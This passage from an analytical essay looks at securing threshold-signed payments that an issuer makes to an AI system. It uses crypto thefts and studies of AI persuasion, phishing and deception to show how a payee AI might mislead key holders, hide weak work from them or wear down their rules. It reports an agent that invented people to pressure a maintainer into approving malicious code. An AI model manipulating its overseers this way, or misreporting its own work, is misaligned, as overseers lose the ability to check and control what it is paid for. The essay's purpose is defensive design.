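The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had the opposite problem in its 2025 election. It used Helios, an online voting system that keeps votes encrypted until trustees jointly decrypt the result. The trustees were three members of the election committee. Each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could decrypt individual votes or the result on their own. The arithmetic of a 3-of-3 threshold is the same for signing payments as for decrypting votes.

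Voting for IACR's presidency and six other posts closed on 14 November. A week later, IACR (2025) announced that one of the three trustees had irretrievably lost his key, which it called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had already submitted their parts, but nobody could decrypt the result without his. IACR voided the election and held a new one that ran until 20 December. The trustee who lost his key resigned from the role.

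IACR also promised a written procedure for trustees and a 2-of-3 threshold. Readers commenting on Schneier's blog post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noticed that any two trustees could now collude, which the original scheme had prevented. One suggested 3-of-5 instead. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance of lockout is 5.9% for 3-of-3, 0.12% for 2-of-3 and 0.008% for 3-of-5. The 3-of-5 scheme also prevents two trustees from acting alone, although ten different groups of three could collude, compared with one under 3-of-3.

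The society could ask its members to vote again. An issuer that pays in points may have no such remedy, because the AI system values only records that pass the check with one particular verification key.

### Calculating the best threshold

The two risks can be combined into one expected loss. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, consider someone who owns bitcoin worth V and chooses the threshold as a fraction, τ = t/n. With probability p the owner can gather enough signatures, and with probability q a thief can. (Here p is the owner's chance of access, not the chance of compromise.) If only the owner can sign, there is no loss. If the owner can't sign, the whole V is lost, whether or not a thief can. If both can sign, they are equally likely to get the money, so the average loss is V/2. The expected loss is therefore

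L = (V/2) × p × q + V × (1 − p)

For the probabilities, Ray and Saraswathi use the simple curves p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2. The numbers a and b show how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the thief. Substituting them gives

L/V = 1/2 − (b − a)τ²/4 + abτ⁴/8

which is smallest when τ = √((b − a)/(ab)).

For a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is √0.6, or about 0.77, which lies between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. At that threshold, the owner is locked out 30% of the time and a thief can sign 25% of the time. Both rates are too high for real money. The values of a and b are illustrative and would be difficult to measure for an actual group of holders.

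Ray and Saraswathi also find that better security calls for a higher threshold, meaning more required signatures. In their model, buying a safe raises b, and the best threshold rises with it. With a = 1, this holds only up to b = 3, above which the thief's probability at the supposed optimum is negative. If the probability stops at zero instead, the best threshold is √(2/b), which falls as security improves.

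The model also treats a 2-of-3 scheme and a 4-of-6 scheme as equivalent because both have τ = 2/3. With 5% risks, however, the binomial formula gives an attacker a 0.73% chance of being able to sign under 2-of-3 but only 0.009% under 4-of-6. The issuer's chance of being unable to sign also falls, from 0.73% to 0.22%. Ray and Saraswathi leave this difference to future research.

*Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) gives each key its own chances of being lost, leaked or stolen, rather than treating all keys as alike. Adding weak keys can help if their weaknesses differ from those of the other keys. In one example, the ordinary keys have a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking. Adding two keys with a 30% chance of leaking and no chance of loss reduces the chance of failure about tenfold. An issuer might combine shares locked in vaults with a widely copied share that is easy to steal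 but almost impossible to lose.

### Different costs for theft and lockout

A bitcoin owner loses the money through either theft or lockout, so it is reasonable to count a loss of V for each. For an issuer, the two losses could differ greatly. If a redeemer enforces a small daily cap, a thief may collect only a few thousand dollars, whereas a lockout could leave the issuer unable to keep promises worth much more. If the payments are points, theft can immediately end the issuer's influence over the AI system.

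The best threshold depends heavily on the assumed costs. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, it falls from 0.77 to about 0.45, close to 2-of-5, if being unable to sign costs 1.5V instead of V. The coin-toss assumption also matters. An owner and a thief race for the same bitcoin, but an issuer and a thief can both keep signing points, so the issuer's ability to sign doesn't reduce the harm. If theft costs the full V even when the issuer can still sign, and lockout costs V as before, the best threshold rises to about 0.89, or 8-of-9. The formula helps show what the choice depends on, but an issuer can't get a threshold from it without first deciding what each failure would cost.

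Ray and Saraswathi assume that the owner's access is independent of the thief's, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. An AI system that studies the holders for months could make this assumption less accurate, for instance by learning which of them are careless with their devices and so likely both to lose a share and to leak one.

The best threshold can also change over time. In one of the paper's examples, a company's three executives start with a 2-of-3 rule. After a year, any one of them can sign, and after five years the chairman can sign alone. This protects against lost keys, and Bitcoin can enforce the dates. In the model, the threshold should fall if both the owner and the attacker become less likely to have access over time. It should rise if attackers gain access faster than holders lose it, which Ray and Saraswathi consider plausible for keys in frequent use.

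An issuer that pays an AI system every week is closer to the second case. A falling threshold would also give the system a date to wait for, after which it would need to compromise only one person. The issuer could limit the lower threshold to payments it had already promised, up to a fixed total, so that the system would gain little by waiting.

### Defaulting on a cooperative system

In a lockout, the issuer breaks its promise to an AI system that may have done everything asked of it. The system has to allow for this possibility when deciding whether to cooperate. In the main example in *Risk-Averse AIs*, the system puts the chance of payment at 51%, and rebellion has an expected value of 0.5. If the 51% doesn't already allow for lost shares, a chance of lockout ℓ reduces the value of cooperating to at most 0.51 × (1 − ℓ). Once ℓ is above about 2%, no payment is large enough to make cooperating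 worth more than rebelling.

Long-term promises easily exceed that limit. Suppose payment is due in 20 years, each holder has a 1% chance per year of losing their share for good, and nobody replaces lost shares. By the due date, the chance of lockout is 63% for a 5-of-5 scheme, 4.5% for 3-of-5 and 1.3% for 5-of-9. Only the 5-of-9 scheme's chance is low enough for an offer to work, and it raises the necessary sum from $394 to about $503, without allowing for the delay. Replacing lost shares promptly would reduce the chance of lockout more than adding holders would, provided that enough of the old shares survive.

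The payee may also be unable to tell a lockout from a refusal, since an issuer that has changed its mind could claim that its holders lost their shares. In the IACR election, anyone could see on the Helios website that two trustees had submitted their parts and one had not. A multisignature could provide similar evidence, because if four valid signatures arrived under a 5-of-9 rule, the payee would know that four holders had tried to pay. With a threshold signature, the payee would normally receive nothing in that case.

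## How key holders are deceived into signing

An attacker who needs three signatures can get three honest key holders to approve a record that does something other than what they believe, instead of stealing three key shares. Two of the largest recent thefts from systems with several signers depended on approvals that authorised people had given. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, and Drift Protocol, a smaller exchange, lost about $285 million in April 2026. Nobody broke a signature algorithm in either case, and neither investigation found a stolen signing key. The pattern is common. *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (The National, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CertiK that the year's largest breaches began with compromised credentials and devices rather than bugs in the programs that hold the money.

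### Bybit's false screen

Bybit kept much of its ether in a multisignature wallet. The keys were stored on hardware wallets, small offline devices that require the owner to confirm each signature. Staff managed the multisignature wallet through the website of Safe, a widely used program for proposing and approving transactions. On 21 February 2025 they prepared a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. Three people saw the expected amount and destination on the website and approved the transfer on their hardware wallets.

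Attackers took over the computer of a Safe developer and used that person's access to change the code that Safe's website sent to users' browsers. The new code did not affect other customers. When Bybit's signers opened their transaction, the website displayed the transfer they expected but sent their devices a different one. Signing it replaced the program that controlled the wallet, so the attackers no longer needed Bybit's signatures and could take about 400,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

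The hardware wallets kept the keys safe and asked for confirmation, as designed, but they displayed technical data and a hash, from which a person could not tell what the transaction would do. This is blind signing, which means approving data whose real effect the signer cannot read on a trustworthy display. All three signers had to rely on the same website to learn what they were signing, so a fourth or fifth signer would have seen the same false transfer.

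### Drift's trusted trading partner

Drift runs on the Solana blockchain. A five-person Security Council controlled its administrative settings, and any two members could approve a change.

The operation against Drift began about six months before the theft, according to Drift's post-mortem, which The Record describes in *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026). People who said they worked for a trading firm approached Drift's staff at a cryptocurrency conference. They knew the technology well and had employment histories that Drift could verify. The two sides set up a group chat, discussed trading strategies for months and met again at conferences in several countries. The firm filled in Drift's forms for new partners in December and January and deposited $1 million of its own money. When the theft began, the firm deleted the chat.

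The theft relied on a Solana feature called a durable nonce, which is unrelated to the secret nonces used to make signatures. An ordinary Solana transaction includes a recent value from the blockchain and expires within a minute or two if nobody submits it. A durable nonce replaces that value with one stored in a special account, so a signed transaction stays valid until someone uses or changes the stored value. This helps people who sign offline or live in different time zones, but it also lets someone collect an approval and use it a week later.

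Drift published a timeline of the final days, which Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* reports:

- **23 March:** Four durable nonce accounts appeared. Two were linked to members of the Security Council and two belonged to the attackers.
- **27 March:** Drift moved to a new council because one member was changing.
- **30 March:** Another durable nonce account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. The attackers now had effective access to two of the five signers.
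- **1 April:** Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. Within minutes, the attackers used the approvals to make themselves administrators.

As administrators, the attackers removed the withdrawal limits and added an asset of their own. The security company BlockSec, which reconstructed the theft from public blockchain data, found that they inflated this asset's price and used it as collateral to take valuable assets through Drift's lending system. Changing the administrator took only two transactions. BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature* reports that they were four slots apart, less than two seconds at Solana's usual speed, and that the council had no required delay between approving a change and carrying it out.

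On the day of the theft, researchers speculated that someone had stolen Drift's private keys. Drift then said it had found no evidence of this and no bug in its programs. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported the next day that observers suspected social engineering, or tricking people instead of breaking into machines. Drift's post-mortem later supported that suspicion. According to PYMNTS's *Drift Issues Bounty on $295 Million Stolen in DeFi Hack* (2026), Drift said in May that the security firm Mandiant had confirmed a link to North Korea, and now put the loss at $295 million.

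It is less clear how the attackers got the two approvals. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* says the attackers misrepresented the transactions to legitimate signers. According to Drift's post-mortem, the attackers may have got into staff devices through code that the trading firm shared and one contributor copied, or through a trial version of an app that the firm urged another contributor to install. Malicious software on a signer's computer could have disguised a transaction much as the Safe website did. Or the signers may have seen the real transaction and believed a false explanation of it. A better display would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

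An AI system that earns signed payments would already work with the issuer's staff every day, and they would expect it to ask for payment, so it wouldn't need six months to reach the position of Drift's trading partner. A long record of good work could win their trust, as the $1 million deposit did for the firm. The face-to-face meetings would be harder for it to arrange, but it could hire people to attend them. Michael Barnhart, an expert on North Korean hacking, told The Record that the Drift operation used three go-betweens. He said people close to the investigation think two of them didn't know what they were involved in.

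### What the signers needed to see

The two thefts compare as follows.

| | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| What the signers saw | A routine transfer between company wallets | Unclear, probably a harmless-looking transaction |
| What their devices showed | A hash and technical data, with no readable account of the effect | Unclear |
| What the signatures did | Replaced the program that controlled the wallet | Gave attackers administrator rights |
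| When they took effect | Almost immediately | Up to two days after the attackers regained access to the council |
| Missing check | A readable display that didn't depend on the website | Approvals that expire, and a delay before a new administrator takes over |

In both cases, the crucial signatures changed who controlled the money, and the large withdrawals followed. An issuer can make this harder by having the payment key's devices sign only payment records. Changing the cap, the list of payees or the group of signers would need a different key and a slower procedure. If a holder then approved a false record, the issuer would lose at most one payment.

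### Signing without people

An exchange could avoid relying on signers who can be deceived by letting software approve payments. Exchanges keep some money in online "hot" wallets that pay out without human approval, so that customers can withdraw quickly (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from such wallets at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

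The Binance attackers deceived engineers instead of signers. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), one engineer installed a tampered program in June while looking for an AI coding tool. In September, another interviewed twice for a fake job and downloaded a coding test containing malicious software onto his work computer. From that computer, and with the help of an internal AI tool, the attackers took over the machines of two more engineers and then reached the service that signs withdrawals.

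That service was supposed to check each request against the company's rules before signing. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reports that the analytics company TRM Labs concluded the service itself signed for the attackers. On Ethereum, the attackers used a signature that gave their own program partial control of a wallet, which might have been phishing. But they emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, including $1.47 billion in bitcoin in a single transaction. Binance said the day after the theft that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key, and its investigation is continuing.

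An HSM doesn't prevent this kind of misuse, so an issuer still needs people to approve large payments. Those people need a reliable way to find out what they are approving.

### Readable records on an independent display

The most direct answer to blind signing is a device that itself reads the payment record, displays the fields and signs exactly those fields. With such a device, Bybit's signers would have seen on its screen that the transaction wasn't a transfer. The device must not take its display text from the computer that prepared the payment, because that computer could send a false description with the record.

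It is hard for a signing device to show key holders what they are approving in cryptocurrency, where a transaction can call any of a huge number of programs and a small device can't explain them all. An issuer of signed payments has an easier task because it designs the payment record. Its devices need to understand only one format with a few fields, and they can reject everything else. The issuer must pay for devices with good screens and software that matches its format, and update all of them whenever the format changes. It also can't use a device that receives only a hash.

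Some fields are hard to read even when the screen shows them accurately. The payee's verification key could be a string of 64 digits and letters, and few people will check all of it. The device could instead store a list of approved payees and display "System A-7" when the key matches. Anyone who can change that list can redirect payments, so adding a name should be as difficult as changing the cap.

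A perfect display also can't correct a holder's false belief about why a payment is due. If Drift's signers saw the real transaction but accepted a false explanation for it, they needed someone to question that explanation.

### Recomputing the hash

Holders whose devices show only a hash can check it on a second computer, which builds the payment record from a copy of the decision and calculates the record's hash. If the two hashes differ, the holder refuses to sign. This would catch a website that displays one record and sends another, and it requires no new signing hardware.

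The method takes a few minutes per payment and is easy to do badly. A hash is usually written as 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. If holders compare only the first eight, an attacker can keep changing the wording of the "reason" field in a false record until its hash begins with the same eight. That takes about 16^8, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which a good graphics card can make in seconds. Matching all 64 is infeasible. A second device with a camera could scan the hash and compare every character, but the holder would then have to trust that device.

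As with offline signing, the copy of the decision has to come by a separate route, or a false record will pass because the hashes match.

### A delay with a veto

With a delay, the issuer announces a payment or a change of rules before it takes effect, and certain people can stop it in the meantime. A one-day delay on new administrators would have made Drift's two-second takeover public a day before it took effect, but someone would still have had to read the announcement and understand it. After the Ronin theft, nobody noticed the missing money for six days.

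Freezing stolen money afterwards is less dependable. Partners helped Binance freeze close to $3 billion within a day, but they could not freeze about as much again. In Drift's case, the investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, had six hours to freeze stolen funds and didn't.

Several signers also provide more protection if each can veto a payment. Suppose each holder in a 3-of-5 scheme has a 30% chance of noticing that a record is false, independently of the others. If another holder can sign in place of one who refuses, the attacker can ask all five and succeeds if at least three miss the problem, which happens 84% of the time. If one refusal stops the payment for everyone, the first three holders asked must all miss it, and the chance falls to 0.7³, or 34%. A holder should therefore be able to halt the payment, not merely withhold a signature.

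Giving each signer a veto lets one person block genuine payments. If each of the three signers wrongly rejects 1% of them, about 3% will be blocked. A hostile or frightened holder could block all of them. The issuer could let four of the five holders override a veto after a week. It can also give vetoes to outside auditors, because someone who stole a veto could only delay payments, not create them.

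A foundation that redeems vouchers can enforce the delay itself. For points, the AI system accepts a valid record as soon as it receives one, so the delay has to come before the last signature. Each holder's device could refuse to respond until a record has been public for three days. With a t-of-n threshold, at least n − t + 1 devices must enforce this, or t of the others could sign immediately. In a 3-of-5 scheme, that means at least three devices, each with a clock that attackers can't change.

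### Approvals that expire

The Drift attackers could gather approvals quietly and choose when to use them. An expiry time inside the signed record prevents this if the verifier checks it and the time limit is short. The last durable nonce account appeared on 30 March and the theft was on 1 April, so a one-week limit would have made no difference. A one-hour limit would have required the attackers to deceive both signers and act within the same hour. They might still have managed it, but with less freedom to wait for the best moment.

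Short time limits are also inconvenient for the issuer. If each of five holders has a 50% chance of being free in any given hour, the chance that at least three are free is also 50%. The issuer would have to schedule signing sessions in advance, and offline signing would make the sessions longer.

Holders also need a way to cancel an approval they regret. If the verifier accepts each serial number only once, holders can sign a harmless record with the same number and have the verifier accept it first. Replacing a council member may also cancel old approvals, but it doesn't end the attackers' access to the remaining members. Drift's attackers regained the access they needed within three days of the change.

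### Confirmation through a separate channel

A holder can also ask the reviewer whether the payment is genuine, by calling a number they already have or walking to the reviewer's office. This catches a false request sent through a compromised email account or chat. The check takes up two people's time and works only if they can recognise each other. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. Meeting in person is safer, as is using a code that the two people agreed on earlier and never typed into a networked computer.

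Drift's staff met their trading partners in person, but this didn't protect them. They could confirm at the meetings that they were still dealing with the same people, but not what those people wanted. Asking the requester for more proof of identity would only have tested how well the attackers had prepared. A key holder should therefore ask a reviewer with no connection to the requester whether the issuer decided to make this payment, for this amount and this work.

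### When an AI system writes the summary

The payment record is short enough to read without a summary, and ordinary software can display it. Independent displays, hash comparisons and expiry times therefore work just as well if the holders use AI systems for their other tasks. But the work being paid for may be a 200-page report or thousands of changes to a program. Holders will probably read an AI-written summary instead of the work itself, and a misleading summary can lead them to approve a payment the system hasn't earned. Every technical check would still pass, since the screen would correctly show 50 units for System A-7 and the hash would match the full report.

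One remedy is to have the summary cite the exact passage behind each statement, so holders can check a few at random. If a summary has 20 statements, two of them false, a holder who checks five has a 45% chance of finding at least one false statement. Three holders who choose their samples separately have an 83% chance between them. Both figures assume that holders recognise a false statement when they check it. If they all check the five statements that the AI system highlights, they may miss both false statements.

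Checking the statements in a summary can't reveal what the summary leaves out. A system that fixed one flaw and introduced another could describe the fix accurately and never mention the new flaw. A summary from a second AI model might mention the new flaw, unless both models tend to miss the same things.

A delay helps if someone learns about the work from another source in the meantime, such as an engineer who sees the program fail. A separate channel helps if the reviewer has examined the work and not just read the same summary. For large payments, the issuer can require a person to reproduce the reported flaw on a test computer before anyone signs, and require the holders to confirm the result with that person directly. Payments for work that nobody can test this way would have to stay small or wait.

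## What is known about AI persuasion of key holders

An AI system that earns signed payments gains from every signature, including those on payments it hasn't earned. It may also advise the key holders on other matters and supply most of their information about its own work. If they already trust it as Drift's staff trusted their false trading partner, it might get their signatures through conversation alone, without a false screen or malicious software.

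The payee might ask a holder to reveal a key share, or to hand over the device and PIN that control it. Every holder knows this is forbidden, so the request is a warning. A request for payment is routine, but to approve an undeserved payment, the holder has to believe something false about the work or overlook a relevant fact.

The payee could also argue, without lying, for looser rules such as a higher daily cap, a shorter delay or a lower threshold. A lower threshold reduces the risk of lockout, and a shorter delay gets payments out sooner. If the holders agree and follow the proper procedure, the change is valid, and so is every payment made under it. A $2,000 daily cap that rises by 10% every quarter exceeds $13,000 after five years, although no single increase looks reckless.

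Nobody appears to have tested AI persuasion on people who guard signing keys. Researchers have tested it on survey participants, email users and players of deception games, who resemble key holders only in some ways.

### Changing opinions

The largest experiments are about politics. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models argue about more than 700 issues with over 76,000 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most effective approach, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen (2025) put the effect of the leading models at 12 to 16 percentage points. Her team also gave small, freely available models further training that brought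 them to the same level, so a payee needn't be one of the largest models to be persuasive.

For a time it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI beat humans who could earn money by persuading, whether it argued for true claims or false ones. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available studies and found an average difference between AI and humans of only 0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible. The results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

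In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid preparation. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. After training for two days against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still less persuasive than it was.

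The AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the trained debaters. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims.

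When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments ended in May 2026, so they don't include the GPT-6 models that took over AISI's simulated network.

### From opinions to actions

Key holders have to decide whether to sign, so studies of behaviour are more relevant than studies of opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects.

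The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A key holder who thinks the AI system does good work but hesitates because a test result is missing is in a similar position, because the system would only have to persuade them to act on an opinion they already hold.

In the last experiment with the canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

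Manipulative language is a poor warning sign. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Some talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics, some to a version told not to deceive, and the rest read one-sided information cards.

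On public policy, the researchers' automated judge found tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of messages from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of messages from the version without those instructions. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the finance task, they were also equally good at getting people to stake their bonus money on an investment. The version without manipulative instructions lost its advantage over the cards only in the health task. An issuer that scanned the payee's messages for manipulation would therefore miss much of the payee's influence.

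### Phishing and imitated voices

A payee, or an outsider with an AI model, might also pretend to be someone else. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent phishing emails to 101 people. The click rate was 12% for generic emails, compared with 54% both for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and for emails that AI had researched and written without human help.

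*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Click rates were lower, at 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by people. But the AI emails cost only about 3 cents each, and the researchers deliberately used models that run on local computers and information from a simple web search. A payee that works with the key holders knows far more about them than such a search would find.

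On a phone call, a key holder may also have to judge whether the voice is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners judged whether scam recordings came from a human or an AI and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They misjudged most of the AI voices and most of the human ones. The sample was small and the voices were strangers', but the results give no reason to think that key holders could reliably tell the difference by ear.

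Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 US adults who heard or read scam calls. Of these, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the rate reached 36% for calls about a relative in distress. The researchers think AI is dangerous today mainly because it makes such calls cheap, not because it persuades people in new ways.

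Knowing about the risk makes people less likely to reveal confidential information to an AI caller, but it doesn't fully protect them. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 240 people played a company secretary and received calls from an AI. In the first group of 60, who were told only to act professionally, 46 gave away confidential information. In the last group of 60, who knew more about the risk, 20 still did.

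### Secrets and long relationships

The closest evidence on whether an AI could get a holder to reveal a key share comes from AISI's deception games, which had 16,000 players. Players earned more if they kept information from an AI partner, but they had to work out whether their partner was an AI. Gausen described AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting the secrets. A secret in a game is much less valuable than a key share, and most players had probably never been trained to keep secrets. Holders whose shares are stored in a hardware device also can't reveal them in conversation, because they don't know them.

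Most AI persuasion experiments last minutes, but an AI payee could know its key holders for years. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 people text with two partners for a week. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. However, the human partners were not professional scammers, and installing an app is a small favour.

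An older source of worry is the AI-box game, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played in the 2000s. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky, in the role of the AI, persuaded the other player to let him out in three games out of five. The games are weak evidence about AI persuasion because both players were human and they kept the conversations secret. Three successes in five attempts are also compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%.

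AISI's *Incident Report* describes a real, unplanned attempt by an AI agent to persuade a human reviewer in July 2026. AISI was running a hacking exercise in which it gave AI agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

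Much like a key holder, the maintainer had a duty to check and the power to say no. One refusal can't show how often others would refuse, and AISI thinks several of the agents' attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real.

### How much carries over to key holders

These experiments are weak evidence of how often an AI system could persuade a key holder to reveal a share. Shifting an opinion by 13 points is very different from getting a trained person to break a rule while a colleague watches. The participants were mostly paid volunteers with nothing to lose, whereas a holder who reveals a share knowingly risks their job. The participants also had no training, no duty to refuse and no colleague beside them.

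The experiments are more relevant to undeserved payments, because a key holder can approve one without knowingly breaking any rule. The holder only has to believe a list of claims about the quality of some work, and participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A key holder may know the subject better than the participants did, but may also have less time.

The experiments most closely match attempts to persuade key holders to loosen the rules, because most of them tested policy questions, and whether to raise a cap is a policy question. The key holder is not being asked to do anything forbidden, and there is no false record for a colleague to notice. The colleague may also have heard the same arguments and agree.

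Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A sceptical colleague may therefore be able to undo the effect of an AI payee's arguments if the key holders trust each other more than they trust the payee. But if the payee has itself become a trusted colleague, the experiments may underestimate how persuasive it would be.

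### Many attempts and several holders

A persuader who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If a key holder has a 1% chance each week of accepting a false payment, the chance of accepting at least one over 52 weeks is 41%. Requiring several holders to sign greatly reduces the risk if they decide separately, because enough of them must accept the same false payment in the same week. In a 3-of-5 scheme where each holder's weekly chance is q, the weekly chance that a false payment is approved is about 10 × q³, or one in 100,000 for q = 1%.

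An argument that convinces every holder can undo most of this protection. Suppose a fifth of each holder's weekly risk comes from arguments that would persuade all five, for instance because the holders all rely on the same report. The table shows the chance of at least one undeserved payment in a year of weekly attempts.

| Weekly chance of persuading each holder | One holder signs alone | 3-of-5, all separate | 3-of-5, a fifth of the risk shared |
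|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 36% | 73% |

The percentages in the first column are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for key holders. But for any small q, shared arguments soon account for nearly all the risk, just as shared faults do for theft.

Persuading holders to reveal shares is different, because revealed shares accumulate as stolen ones do. At the same 1% a week, each holder has a 41% chance of revealing a share within a year, and there is a 33% chance that at least three of the five will, even though they decide separately. Support for looser rules also lasts beyond the week, so a payee could win over one holder at a time before anyone proposes a change.

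These figures assume that failed attempts have no consequences for the payee. Suppose instead that a single holder gives in 1% of the time and reports 20% of the failed attempts, and that the first report ends the payee's access. The payee's chance of succeeding before being reported is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%, even with unlimited attempts. Reporting works well against requests for key shares, which are always improper, but does little against a reasonable-sounding case for a higher cap, because the holder has nothing improper to report.

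### The payee as the source of news

A payee that reports on its own work can mislead by omission. For example, it could complete 40 tasks, 30 well and 10 badly, and tell the reviewers only about the 30. It might also choose which problems to mention first, or describe its results just before a vote on the cap.

People are not good at noticing that an adviser is unreliable unless they get feedback from outside the conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI adviser, which for some participants always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the adviser 21% of the time if it was always wrong and 67% of the time if it was always right. Participants who didn't see the correct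 answers followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time.

Trust in the AI advisers also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In an experiment that did provide feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. A key holder may therefore trust the payee too much at first, and long experience with the payee won't correct this if the payee also reports the outcomes.

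In the 40-task example, reviewers can address the problem by sampling the work instead of the report. If they pick eight tasks at random from the full list, they have a 92% chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones. This works only if someone other than the payee keeps the list and the reviewers can recognise bad work. Jones and colleagues gave their participants the right answer immediately and with certainty, but the right answer for a piece of safety research might take years to emerge.

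### Rules for contact and review

Nobody seems to have tried the following protections on actual key holders, so the case for them rests on the experiments above and on common sense.

A rule against private contact could require the payee to submit each claim in writing, in a fixed form that all the holders and an outside auditor can read. A length limit would remove much of the advantage that AI gets from volume. In the debating experiment, such a limit reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a trained expert. The payee would still need a way to contest a payment the issuer wrongly refused, such as a written appeal to the same group. The rule is hard to follow if the holders use the same AI model as the payee for their daily work, because another copy could make the payee's case. The holders would have to use different tools, or the issuer would have to choose holders who don't work with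 the payee.

Before the work begins, the issuer can write down what earns a payment, such as a security flaw that an engineer can reproduce. Reviewers then have to settle a question of fact, so the payee gains nothing by arguing eloquently that the work mattered. But a payee can meet the letter of the criteria without serving their purpose, and the issuer can't anticipate every useful discovery.

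They also move the pressure to the criteria themselves. The issuer could discuss a change, then wait several months without further contact on the subject before voting. The AI's effect on opinions fell by about 85% in the months after a single conversation, so some weakly supported changes might fail. The effect will not decline this way if the payee raises the subject every week. Holders should also compare each proposed cap with the original as well as the latest, so that a long series of small increases stays visible.

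Having independent engineers test the payee's work on computers the payee can't control has the best experimental support, because feedback allowed people in experiments to stop following a bad adviser. It also reduces the shared risk in the table if different key holders receive evidence from different people. It is the most expensive option, since the issuer must pay skilled people to repeat work that it bought an AI system to do.

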